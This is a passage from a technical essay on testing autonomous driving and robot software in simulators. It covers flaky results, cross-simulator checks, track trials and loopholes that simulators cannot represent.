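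A repeatable result can still be wrong. In the flakiest CARLA scenario in the 2025 study, the car drove straight through a street barrier. Osikowicz and colleagues watched the recordings and found that it did so in all ten runs. Only the collision sensor's count varied, from zero to five. A tester who checked only the car's path would have called the test perfectly repeatable, even though a software bug had let the car pass through a solid object. The slide might also appear in every run, because a contact error that doesn't depend on timing or chance will recur.

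### Near misses and lucky runs

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) distinguishes hard from soft flakiness. A test is hard flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others. Soft flakiness is the gap between the test's highest and lowest scores across runs, whether or not the verdict changes. If the walking robot scored 0.11 in one run and 0.02 in another, the difference would be soft flakiness. If it scored 0.02 and −0.05, the test would also be hard flaky.

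Across five combinations of simulator and driving software, the share of hard-flaky tests ranged from 1 to 74 percent. In four of the five, it exceeded 6 percent for at least one way of scoring the car. Testers therefore cannot assume that a rate measured in one simulator will hold in another.

A search can also select for errors caused by flakiness. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The repeated runs found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the combination. Some of those may be real failures that a single run would miss. In one test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another, and both runs looked realistic. In a different test, the car drove uneventfully in one run, but in another it suddenly left the road, crossed a parking lot and crashed into a building.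 A search that keeps the worst of several runs treats both failures as equally good results.

Because reruns are slow, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from one run whether a test is flaky. In three of the combinations, the classifiers had F1 scores of 85, 82 and 96 percent and beat a simpler method that needs at least two runs. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that get flagged. The team left out one combination because it was too slow and another because hardly any of its tests were flaky. Such a classifier can help testers choose which tests to rerun, but it predicts only whether the verdict would vary, not which verdict is right.

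The number of reruns a tester needs depends on what they want to rule out. Five reruns will all reproduce a finding about 3 percent of the time if it appears in half of all runs, and about 59 percent of the time if it appears in nine out of ten. A rule that all five must reproduce it therefore discards many findings that usually recur. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend starting with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, and adding runs for scenarios that behave in many different ways.

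### Searching in two simulators at once

Sorokin and colleagues ran one lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators. They call a failure simulator-agnostic if it recurs when the same system is given the same test in another simulator with equivalent capabilities. They built a search program, MultiSim, to look for such failures directly.

MultiSim tests a network that steers a car from camera images. Ten numbers describe each road, five for the angles of its segments and five for their lengths. The search works as follows:

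1. It generates 20 random roads.
2. It runs the car on each road in two simulators. Each simulator contributes one score, the greatest distance between the car and the center of its lane. A distance of more than 2.2 m is a failure.
3. It calculates a disagreement term, which is the difference between the two scores.
4. It measures how much the road differs from the roads in an archive, and adds the road to the archive if the difference is large enough.
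5. It favors roads with large deviations in both simulators, little disagreement and little resemblance to earlier roads.
6. It creates new roads by swapping segments between the favored ones and changing an angle or a length, and replaces some of the weaker roads with random ones. Then it returns to step 2.

MultiSim ranks one road above another only if the first is at least as good on all four values and better on at least one. Because the values aren't added together, a huge deviation in one simulator doesn't automatically outweigh a safe drive in the other. The archive keeps the search from returning hundreds of copies of one difficult bend.

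After the search, Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failing roads by how sharply they curved and how many turns they had, then chose up to three roads from each group. They ran each chosen road five times in a third simulator, which the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed in all five runs.

On average, 70 percent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47 percent for searches in a single simulator and 65 percent for digital siblings, an earlier method by Biagiola and others. Digital siblings runs a separate search in each of two simulators, reruns each search's roads in the other simulator and merges the results. It can therefore spend hours refining roads that fail in only one of them.

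### An uneven comparison

The 47 percent comes from a stricter check, because a failure found by a single-simulator search had to recur in both of the remaining simulators, while a failure found by MultiSim had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more.

A fairer comparison would start with failures that occurred in two simulators and count how many recur in the third. Suppose failures from a single-simulator search recur in each of the other two simulators equally often and independently. If 47 percent recur in both, about 69 percent recur in each, because 0.69 × 0.69 is roughly 0.47. A tester could discard the failures that don't recur in the second simulator, and about 69 percent of the rest would recur in the third, which is close to MultiSim's 70 percent. The share would be higher if a failure that recurs in one simulator is more likely to recur in the other, which seems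 plausible.

So the averages don't show that joint search produces more trustworthy failures than searching in one simulator and checking the results in another. Joint search might still find more valid failures in the same time, but the evidence is mixed. For DAVE-2, a convolutional network, one single-simulator search found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators. For TCP, a network that also receives a planned route, two of the three pairs found significantly more than most of the single-simulator searches.

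The averages also don't show how much the results vary between driving networks. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair of simulators and the same search, 99 percent of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98 percent for a vision transformer, but only 26 percent for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that some networks are more sensitive to differences in vehicle physics and others to differences in the images. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and testers can't yet use it to choose a pair for a new system.

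The MultiSim researchers also trained a classifier to predict disagreements from the shape of the road, so that the search could skip roads on which the simulators would probably differ. The predicted disagreements were mostly near the boundary between passing and failing roads. This makes sense, because a car that strays 2.1 m in one simulator and 2.3 m in the other can pass the first test and fail the second, although the simulators nearly agree. Conversely, MultiSim treats two runs as similar even if the car strays too far at the first bend in one simulator and at the last bend in the other. To check a finding, a tester would therefore compare the scores and the car's behavior as well as the verdicts.

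### Fast simulators and slow ones

MultiSim treats its simulators as equals. Engineers more often have a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one, and want to know how much they can trust the fast one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) studied this for two pieces of driving software, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, which research groups also run on real vehicles.

The simulators differed in fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the real system's sensing, dynamics and interactions. For Autoware Mini, the high-fidelity simulator was CARLA, which generates laser-scanner readings and calculates the car's motion as that of a rigid body. The low-fidelity simulator gave the software every obstacle's exact position and moved the car by a simple geometric rule. Low-fidelity tests ran between 1.8 and 4 times as fast as high-fidelity ones.

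The team ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, including a pedestrian crossing the road, a slower car cutting in and a lane change on a highway. The verdicts matched in 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. Nearly all the matching verdicts were passes. Only 1.7 percent of scenarios, about ten, failed in both simulators.

| | Autoware Mini | FrenetiX |
|---|---|---|
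| Scenarios with the same verdict | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Same verdict expected by chance | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| Low-fidelity failures that recurred in high fidelity | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| High-fidelity failures that low fidelity caught | 25.4% | 11.3% |

The figures in the second row follow from the others. For FrenetiX, they imply that the low-fidelity simulator failed the software in about 26 percent of scenarios and the high-fidelity simulator did so in about 15 percent. If the verdicts were independent, both simulators would still pass the software in about 63 percent of scenarios and fail it in about 4 percent, so they would agree in about 67 percent. Actual agreement was slightly lower than that for FrenetiX and about one percentage point higher than chance for Autoware Mini. The overall agreement rate of 78.5 percent mostly reflects how many scenarios are easy.

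*SimFusion* assigns failure percentages of 6.5 and 11.3 to Autoware Mini and the other pair to FrenetiX, but they fit the agreement rates only if the names are swapped, as in the table. The paper also states that the low-fidelity simulator missed failures more often than it produced false ones, but its percentages imply the reverse. The two rows may have been swapped. Either way, no more than about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, and with so few shared failures the exact values are uncertain.

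The mismatch is a bigger problem in a search for failures. In the cut-in scenario, the team ran six searches entirely in the low-fidelity simulator, with a total of 3,675 tests, and none produced a failure that was confirmed in CARLA. Six searches in CARLA found 772 failures in 1,920 tests.

### Predicting when the fast simulator is enough

SimFusion chooses a simulator for each scenario. It first trains a classifier on scenarios already run in both simulators. The classifier takes a scenario's settings, such as the speed of the car and the distance of the pedestrian, and estimates the probability that the two simulators will give the same verdict. The scenario runs in the fast simulator if the estimate is above 0.8 and in the slow one otherwise. The search uses the resulting score to propose new scenarios. At the end, the team reruns the reported failures in the slow simulator.

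In the same search time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the high-fidelity simulator. It also made 31 percent fewer high-fidelity runs. It found 1.6 times as many confirmed failures as a method that predicts the scores themselves and skips the simulation when the prediction seems safe.

The classifier may contribute less than Sorokin and colleagues claim. Their best classifiers had F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.86 for the two Autoware Mini scenarios and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If those scores count agreement as the outcome to detect, a program that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX.

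The team also tried choosing the simulator at random. The classifier found 17 percent more failures than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22 percent more for FrenetiX. For Autoware Mini, SimFusion found about 2.1 times as many failures as high fidelity alone. Dividing by 1.17 suggests that random choice would have found about 1.8 times as many, so most of the gain seems to come from mixing the simulators.

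Speed can't fully explain this. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion found 38 percent more failures than the high-fidelity search while running slightly fewer tests, 305 compared with 320 on average. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the simulators rank the same scenarios differently, so a search using both can reach regions that a search using only one would miss. This may be right, but they don't test it separately.

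The fast simulator also misses some failures. The team sampled scenarios that had passed in it and that SimFusion had not checked further, then ran them in the slow simulator. There, 20 percent failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16 percent failed for FrenetiX. Rerunning only the reported failures would never reveal these. Someone testing a specification would face the same problem if a crude simulator filtered out behaviors before a better one could run them.

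### Bugs in the driving software and in the simulator

Counting failures can make simulator errors look more or less common than counting their causes would. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveFuzz, a program that repeatedly changes the route, weather, other road users and invisible slippery patches in a driving scenario and looks for collisions, traffic violations and cars that stop moving. If a run contains no violation, DriveFuzz scores how recklessly the car drove, for example how hard it accelerated, and uses the score to choose the next changes.

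DriveFuzz ran in CARLA and found 33 new bugs. Of these, 17 were in Autoware, an open-source driving system, 13 were in CARLA's own driving program, and 3 (about 9 percent) were in the simulator itself. In MultiSim's experiments, by contrast, 53 percent of the failures from single-simulator searches didn't recur in both of the other simulators.

These figures measure different things. One bug in the collision code can cause hundreds of failing tests. Many simulator defects also aren't bugs in the usual sense. A tire model that gives slightly too much grip may do exactly what its programmer intended, so nobody would report it. When Kim and colleagues published, the developers had confirmed only 10 of the 34 reported bugs, a number that includes one already known. The count at least shows that a search in one simulator can find mostly genuine faults in the system under test, even if some of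 its results come from the simulator.

### From agreement to the real machine

More expensive simulators don't necessarily agree more closely. According to Sorokin and colleagues, Borg and others tested a pedestrian detection system on a large set of scenarios in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators that the car industry uses. The safety violations and the system's behavior were inconsistent between the two simulators. Borg and others concluded that testing in a single simulator may be unreliable.

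Such a disagreement may arise because the tests were unequal, so it does not prove that a failure is a simulation artifact. In MultiSim's experiments, the Udacity simulator's car could steer less sharply than the cars in the other two simulators, which may explain why so many failures appeared only in Udacity. A real car with the same steering limit might fail on those roads too. When Udacity was paired with BeamNG, the two simulators also ran on different computers, because neither computer could run both. If an engineer moves the walking robot to a second engine but enters the wrong motor strength, the slide may stop because of that error rather than because of how the second engine models contact.

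Agreement can also mislead, because simulators share approximations. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so a failure that occurs in both is weaker evidence that the failure is real than one that occurs in two unrelated engines. Similarly, two engines used for legged robots may have different contact equations but both replace every mesh with its convex hull, or both leave out motor heating. Comparing them will not expose an artifact that depends on the shared simplification.

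Suppose a search returns 100 findings, of which 60 would work in deployment and 40 are simulation artifacts. A second simulator reproduces 80 percent of the real ones, or 48. If its errors are mostly independent of the first simulator's, it might reproduce 10 percent of the artifacts, or 4, and 92 percent of the 52 recurring findings would be real. But if the two simulators share the error behind most of the artifacts, the second might reproduce 70 percent of them, or 28. Then only 63 percent of the 76 recurring findings would be real, compared with 60 percent before the check. In both cases, the check rejects 12 findings that would have worked in deployment.

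A search that uses both simulators from the start can make shared errors more prominent. MultiSim favors tests on which its simulators agree, so it removes behavior that exploits an error in only one of them but keeps behavior that exploits an error they share. The third simulator can catch such a case only if it doesn't have the same error.

None of these studies used a real vehicle to decide which failures were valid. MultiSim used a third simulator. SimFusion used a high-fidelity simulator, which for Autoware Mini was CARLA, where nearly half of Osikowicz and colleagues' scenarios were flaky. The SimFusion team reran inconsistent cases and saw little flakiness in its own preliminary tests, but those checks only measure whether CARLA's results are repeatable. In the digital siblings study, Biagiola and others found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a digital twin better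 than either did alone. A digital twin is built to match a particular machine, so it is closer to the real system, but it is still a simulation. Tests on tracks and physical robots are needed to find out how often results that simulators agree on hold for real systems.

A finding's failure to recur in a second simulator is weaker evidence of an artifact in specification testing than in the driving studies. Small changes in the physics can easily cause a driving failure, whereas a finding in specification testing requires the robot to succeed at the task as the formula describes it. The robot that knocks over the table, for example, still has to stay upright and get 5 m ahead. A gait tuned to one engine may stumble in another, and then robustness becomes negative and the finding disappears, although the specification defect remains. Before drawing a conclusion, the engineer could let the search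 adapt the gait to the second engine as part of diagnosing an individual finding.

A positive score in the second engine isn't enough to confirm the finding either, because the same controller might steer the robot around the table there, satisfying the formula in the way the engineer intended. The finding recurs only if the robot satisfies the formula and also knocks the table over.

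## What physical tests confirm and what simulation misses

Simulators can agree with each other and still be wrong about the real machine, so a tester has to check a finding on the machine to be sure of it. Fremont and colleagues found simulated runs in which their self-driving car came too close to a hesitating pedestrian, then repeated some of them on a test track with the real car and a dummy. As with the other driving studies, their rates apply to specification testing only by analogy.

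### Seven tests on a track

The team first built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. They then described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for test scenarios. The pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, walks at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and then continues, while the car turns right across the pedestrian's path. The starting delay and the place and length of the hesitation vary, each with equal probability across its range. The safety requirement is

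G(dist > 2.5)

where dist is the distance in meters between the center of the car and the center of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's center, so the center of a pedestrian directly ahead must stay 40 cm clear of it. A run's robustness is its smallest distance minus 2.5.

The team simulated 1,294 tests drawn at random from these ranges, and about 2 percent violated the requirement. Plots of robustness against the settings showed one main cluster of unsafe tests. Other unsafe tests had long starting delays, which the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce. The team picked two unsafe tests from the main cluster (F1 and F2), three safe tests close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3) and two safe tests with only safe neighbors (S1 and S2). Picking the unsafe tests from a cluster made sense because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and a small timing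 error could have made an isolated failure disappear.

The car was a Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. The study reports 23:

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
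| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The two tests that were unsafe in simulation were run 8 times on the track. Five of those runs were unsafe (62.5 percent), including one in which the car hit the dummy. The five tests that were safe in simulation were run 15 times on the track, and 14 of those runs were safe (93.3 percent).

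These samples are small. Even if all the runs were independent, which repeated runs of one test are not, 5 out of 8 would be compatible with a true rate between about 24 and 91 percent, and 14 out of 15 with a true rate between about 68 and nearly 100 percent.

Even if most tests that are safe in simulation are also safe on the track, there can be many exceptions. Nearly 1,270 of the simulated tests were safe. If 1 in 15 of them failed on the track, that would be about 85 real failures, compared with about 16 among the 26 or so tests that were unsafe in simulation. The true number is probably much lower than 85, because the one unsafe track run came from a test the team had chosen for being close to a failure. Still, a tester who replays only the simulated failures would miss any failures among the safe ones.

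The team drew tests at random and then looked for clusters, which probably helped the results carry over to the track. A search that minimized robustness would have been more likely to settle on failures that depend on simulator errors, and fewer of those might have recurred there.

### How closely the runs matched

The simulator could predict the correct verdict but the wrong behavior. In M3, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 m on one track run. On one run of S1, whose neighbors were all safe in simulation, the car came within 29 cm of violating the requirement. Some of this variation may come from the hand-started dummy or from errors in the car's starting position rather than from the simulator.

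To measure the simulator's own contribution, the team entered the timings from four recorded track runs into the simulator and simulated each run five times. They compared the car's paths using two measures. The Skorokhod distance gives the largest mismatch between two timed paths, so a path that is 1 m off at a single point, or 1 second late throughout, has a distance of 1. Dynamic time warping averages the mismatch over the whole path.

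| | Track compared with simulation | Simulations compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Skorokhod distance | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The simulations resembled each other much more than they resembled the track runs. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope accurately. Apollo also would not drive from the real car's recorded starting position, so the team had to move the simulated car a little.

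A simulated failure can also recur in a physical test for a different reason. Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's data to work out a likely cause for each unsafe track run. In the F1 run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the other unsafe F1 run, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. The team doesn't give causes for the simulated failures, so the track runs confirm that F1 is a dangerous test, but not that the car failed for the same reasons in simulation. Similarly, if the walking robot's feet slid in the building because someone had just waxed the floor, the recurrence wouldn't show that the contact model was correct.

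The study covers one car at one junction, with software from January 2019. The Gemini Robotics Team's comparison of a video model with real robots was much larger, but most of it measured how often policies succeed at ordinary tasks, not whether individual failures recur.

### A sensor error that the simulator left out

Replaying a real run in a simulator can expose the simulator's omissions that are hard to see when a simulated run is repeated physically. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2019), Wagner, Groh and colleagues recorded a self-driving car traveling at 100 km/h when another car cut in ahead of it and braked. They then re-created the drive in a simulator that ran the same driving software.

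An accurate satellite positioning system showed that the car's own sensors had placed the other car about 1.4 m farther away than it really was. When the simulator used the true positions, the software saw a nearer car than it had seen on the road, which can change how it drives. This made the replay less faithful to the recorded drive even though the positions were more accurate, so Wagner and colleagues propose adding sensor models that reproduce the original sensor errors.

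### Using a few physical trials to guide the search

Physical trials are too slow to check every candidate, but a few of them can show which kinds of behavior the simulator gets wrong. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) built a search around this idea in *The Transferability Approach*. It works roughly as follows:

1. An evolutionary search improves controllers in the simulator.
2. Now and then, it picks a controller that behaves unlike those already tried on the robot, and the team runs that controller on the robot.
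3. The team measures the disparity, which is how far the real behavior departs from the simulated behavior.
4. A simple statistical model uses the measured disparities to predict the disparity of controllers that nobody has run on the robot.
5. The search favors controllers with a high simulated score and a low predicted disparity. Like MultiSim, it treats these as separate goals.

Suppose the engineer tries this on the walking robot. A gait that shakes the feet 20 times a second covers 5.9 m in simulation and 0 m in the building, so its disparity is 5.9 m. A gait with two steps a second covers 5.3 m in simulation and 5.1 m in the building, so its disparity is 0.2 m. One simple way to predict a new gait's disparity is to average these two disparities, weighting each by the inverse square of the difference in frequency between its gait and the new one.

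A gait at 14 Hz is 6 Hz from the shaking gait and 12 Hz from the walking one, so the shaking gait gets four times the weight. The prediction is (4 × 5.9 + 0.2) ÷ 5, or about 4.8 m. For a gait at 5 Hz, the walking gait gets 25 times the weight, and the prediction is about 0.4 m. After two trials, the search can already use these predictions to avoid fast shaking.

Koos and colleagues tested the method on navigation with a small wheeled robot and walking with a four-legged robot. In both cases, about ten physical experiments were enough to find controllers that worked well on the robot, far fewer than evolving them on the robot itself would take.

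For specification testing, the method should push the search away from simulation artifacts and toward findings that would also work in deployment. But it depends on comparing the right features. If the engineer described gaits only by their frequency, a slow gait that exploited a collision bug would get a low predicted disparity. The penalty could also steer the search away from a real loophole because the simulator gets its details wrong. Physical trials can correct the simulator's predictions only for behaviors that the simulator can produce.

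### Loopholes with no variable in the simulator

A physics engine stores the state of its world as a list of numbers, such as the robot's joint angles and the table's position and speed. At each step, it calculates the next list from the current one and the motor commands. Every trajectory the search produces is a sequence of these lists, so anything that isn't represented in the list and doesn't change any number in it can't affect the trajectory.

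Besides objects such as the cleaning trolley that the robot could ride, a simulator can also leave out how the robot's position is measured. In the simulator, x is the torso's coordinate. Suppose that in the building, x comes from a ceiling camera that tracks a bright sticker on the robot's torso. If the sticker comes loose, the robot could kick it past the 5 m mark and stay where it is. The measured x would reach 5, the torso would still be high enough, and the robot would satisfy the formula without going anywhere. No simulated robot can do this because the simulator has no sticker or camera.

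A side effect that the simulator doesn't model is harder to notice. Suppose the robot gets a better grip by digging the edges of its feet into a wooden floor. The simulated floor has a friction coefficient but can't be scratched. The search may well return this gait, which would ruin a real floor. The engineer would accept it because in simulation it looks like an ordinary good walk.

Searching more behaviors doesn't help with any of these. A large enough search will almost certainly find a bug that one behavior in 10,000 triggers, but it can't find an exploit that no simulated behavior can trigger.

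Adding the missing variable makes it possible for the search to find a loophole but doesn't guarantee that it will. The sticker must also come loose under realistic forces, and the simulated camera must lose track of the torso the way the real one would.

Information can also be lost after the simulator calculates it, if nobody records it. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) analyzes this problem in a benchmark for programs that repair robot software. The benchmark grades a repair by driving a simulated robot and checking measurements such as speed, distance to the goal and collisions. If σ is the full state of the system and π(σ) is the part that the grader observes, then two repairs with the same π(σ) must get the same grade. A stricter rule or a robustness score can't separate them, because both are calculated from the same observations.

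Tuzikov wrote 11 fake repairs that hide a fault without fixing it. In one case, setting a parameter to zero while the robot is running makes the program divide by zero. The real repair limits the parameter to valid values. The fake one accepts the new value, reports success and stores it where nothing reads it, so the program ignores every later change to that parameter, including legitimate ones. The fake repair didn't noticeably change how the robot moved.

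The benchmark's grading rule accepted all 11 fakes. When Tuzikov compared the distributions of the same measurements, one version of the test rejected 4 fakes and none of 5 genuine repairs. Another version, which rejected more readily, caught 7 fakes but also rejected one genuine repair. The original rule had therefore left some of the information in the measurements unused. Tuzikov attributes the fakes that still passed to what the grader doesn't observe, although more runs might reveal faint differences in some of them.

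The two kinds of loss need different remedies. If the simulator calculates the force on the floor but the monitor discards it, the engineer only has to save it. If the simulator doesn't model floor damage, someone has to build that model.

### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

An experiment in electronics shows what a search can find without a simulator. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a chip whose cells and connections a program can rearrange. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without using a clock. Thompson loaded each candidate onto the real chip and scored its output.

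Thompson's search found a working circuit, but some of its cells had no wired path to the output. When he fixed the values of those cells, the circuit still performed worse. They may have influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to a different part of the same chip.

An ordinary logic simulator treats the cells as gates that affect each other only through wires, so the unconnected cells would have made no difference in simulation and the search would not have selected for them. Thompson's circuit isn't itself a loophole, because it did what he wanted on the chip where it evolved, but it shows that a search run on physical hardware can use effects that the simulator doesn't model at all.

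In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) describe a clearer loophole. Their search connected transistors on a circuit board through programmable switches and rewarded circuits whose output oscillated at a target frequency. They wanted an oscillator, which generates its own signal, but some circuits instead picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an antenna.

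The circuit's output scored well, but the circuit was a radio receiver, not an oscillator. A standard circuit simulator calculates voltages and currents in a network of listed components. Unless someone adds an antenna and a signal for it to receive, the simulated circuit produces no output and gets a low score, so a search in that simulator would have missed the loophole.

Even a physical test can differ from deployment. If a manufacturer installed the radio circuit in a product far from any computer, the circuit would lose its signal and no longer satisfy the specification. Whether the radio counts as a specification defect depends on where the circuit will be used, and the same is true of a bug in a video game. But the experiment did show that a circuit could score well without generating its own signal.

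### How many known bugs a simulator can reproduce

Studies of robot software provide some numbers on how often missing variables matter, which the evolved circuits don't show. These studies start with known bugs and examine whether a simulator could have revealed them.

*Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (Sotiropoulos et al., 2017) examined bugs in the navigation software of Mana, a research robot for rough terrain. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos et al., 2020) reports that only one of the 33 bugs needed a high-fidelity simulator. That bug involved mechanical vibration, which the simulator didn't model.

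Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, examined 228 bug fixes in ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software for drones, planes and ground vehicles. They expected most of the bugs to be hard to reproduce and found the opposite:

| Needed to trigger or observe the bug | Bugs out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Specific physical hardware | 10 |
| Environmental conditions, such as wind, obstacles or unreliable sensors | 22 |
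| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

At least 183 bugs (80 percent) needed none of the things in the first three rows, even if no bug appears in more than one of those rows. Five of the ten hardware bugs were in code for particular devices, four affected lights and sounds, and one appeared only on hardware with little memory. Two of the environmental bugs required a person to throw a plane into the air, which a simulator could include only if somebody thought to add it.

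Timperley and colleagues mostly judged the bugs by reading the code changes and their descriptions, and ran the faulty software only in some cases. Two of them labeled each bug independently and disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels. A third person settled the disagreements. They demonstrated their own testing program on three of the bugs.

The sample probably favors simulation as well. It contains only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, and the team couldn't tell whether developers had found many of them in the field or in a simulator. A simulator can reproduce a bug found with it. The team also excluded ArduPilot's submarine software because it had no simulator.

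Tuzikov's benchmark gives another high figure with a similar limitation. Tuzikov prepared 38 defects in a widely used robot navigation system and kept the 33 for which repeated simulations showed a clear difference between the faulty and repaired software. In some of the rejected cases, mission timing caused the apparent difference. But Tuzikov chose the 38 for use in a simulator, so 33 out of 38 isn't an estimate for robot bugs in general. Even after dedicated searches, the benchmark contains almost no collision-checking faults that involve robots with complicated outlines.

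### A weeding robot in the field and in simulation

Robert and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the same robot both ways. Oz is a small robot that weeds between rows of vegetables and turns around at red stakes. Its manufacturer, Naïo Technologies, had recorded 23 navigation failures during five sessions in the field. The researchers ran the navigation software in randomly generated virtual fields without knowing those results, then compared the causes:

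| Real problem | Found in the field | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty U-turns, often at a bad angle or into the wrong row | yes | yes |
| U-turns that need more space than the limit allows | no | yes |
| Wrong guesses when the robot loses sight of a row | yes | yes |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | yes | yes, after a change to the checks |
| Seeing one red stake as two | yes | no |
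| Driving too far after skidding | yes | no |

The simulation found three of the five problems from the field, including the faulty U-turns that caused most of the failures. It also produced two spurious problems. A fault in the simulation scripts delayed some emergency stops, and the crude physics let the robot go too fast downhill. Another possible problem remained undiagnosed.

Both problems that the simulation missed depended on things the simulator left out. Real camera images contained artifacts that made one stake look like two, whereas the simulated images were too clean. The simulator also didn't model wheel skid accurately, so the robot's position estimate didn't go wrong as it did in the physical tests.

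Other differences between the simulation and field results came from the choice of checks and virtual fields rather than from missing physics. The poor alignment had also occurred in the simulator, but the automatic checks didn't test for it until the researchers changed one of them. The field tests exposed some of the wrong guesses in rows where many consecutive plants hadn't grown, while the virtual fields had gaps of only two or three plants. The simulator could have produced longer gaps if the researchers had specified them. Physical tests can miss problems too. The operators in the field may not have noticed the oversized U-turns because they didn't measure exactly how much space the robot used.

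These studies concern software faults, so their rates apply to specification loopholes only by analogy. A software bug usually appears only under one particular set of conditions, whereas a search for loopholes can use anything in the robot's surroundings that raises its score. Simulator omissions that hardly matter for finding bugs may therefore matter more for finding loopholes.

### Looking for what the search never produced

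An engineer can confirm or reject a search's findings by replaying them physically, but can't replay a loophole the search missed. To look for missed loopholes, the engineer needs a source of behaviors other than the simulator.

Physical trials are the most direct way to find harm that the simulator couldn't show. Besides replaying suspicious findings, the engineer can run some of the behaviors that looked fine in simulation, as Fremont and colleagues did with their safe tests. If a robot's gait gouges the floor, the damage would be visible on its first walk. Small searches on the real machine can reveal more, as the radio circuit shows, but they risk damage and test few behaviors. If 23 independent trials all go well, a problem could still occur in up to about 12 percent of such trials, at the 95 percent confidence level.

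It helps to record more than the formula needs. Robert and colleagues recommend saving as much raw data as possible and analyzing it afterward. They could apply their revised alignment check to old runs without repeating them. An engineer who saves video of the floor and the torso can later look for scratches or a missing sticker, even if nobody thought of either during the trials.

Incident records cover far more hours of operation than any trial, and they include conditions that no tester arranged. But they are weaker evidence of loopholes, because people report crashes more readily than they report a machine that meets its target in a bad way. A robot that scratches floors might appear only in a maintenance log. Engineers should therefore read complaints and repair records as well as accident reports.

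A list of the variables the simulator omits can guide both the trials and the search through the records. To make it, the engineer goes through everything the machine touches, senses or changes, and notes whether the simulator represents it. For Oz, the list would start with the weeding tools, because the simulator ignores the commands that control them. Suppose a specification rewarded Oz only for driving along every row. A robot that dragged its tools through the vegetables would look perfect in simulation, but with the tools on the list, the engineer would know to check the crops in the field.

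The list also shows which additions to the simulator are worth the effort. Damaged crops are an obvious concern for a weeding robot, so the engineer might add a simple rule that counts the plants its tools touch, even without modeling the soil. But such a list contains only what its writer thinks of, and radio signals from other machines in the room would be easy to leave out.

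## Tests that trace a finding to its cause

Running every finding on the real robot would be slow and would wear the robot out, so the engineer needs quicker tests to run first. Most of these tests change one part of the simulation and keep the specification the same. If the finding disappears, the part that changed may have caused it.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these tests to explain why objects flew out of their containers in robot benchmarks. In one run, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s although the robot was not touching it, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The benchmarks test robot policies against fixed requirements, so the results apply to specification testing only by analogy, but the same methods can trace a suspicious success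 to its cause.

### Rerunning the finding

The easiest test is to rerun the finding with nothing changed. If it doesn't recur, it depended on chance or timing, and later tests will be hard to interpret. If it disappears after an engineer changes the friction, for example, it might have disappeared anyway. Zhou and colleagues ran one policy three times on the can task, and 15 of the 37 starting scenes ended in success in some runs and failure in others.

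Exact replay removes this uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues recorded every motor command, rebuilt the scene from the same random seed, and sent the same commands from the first step. The replays matched the recordings to the last digit. Restarting from a state saved halfway through didn't work in PhysX, the engine behind the can task, because PhysX can't fully restore its record of earlier contacts. In a benchmark that uses MuJoCo, all 400 replays matched when the team also restored the starting guess that the contact solver carries over from one step to the next, but none of 33 matched without it.

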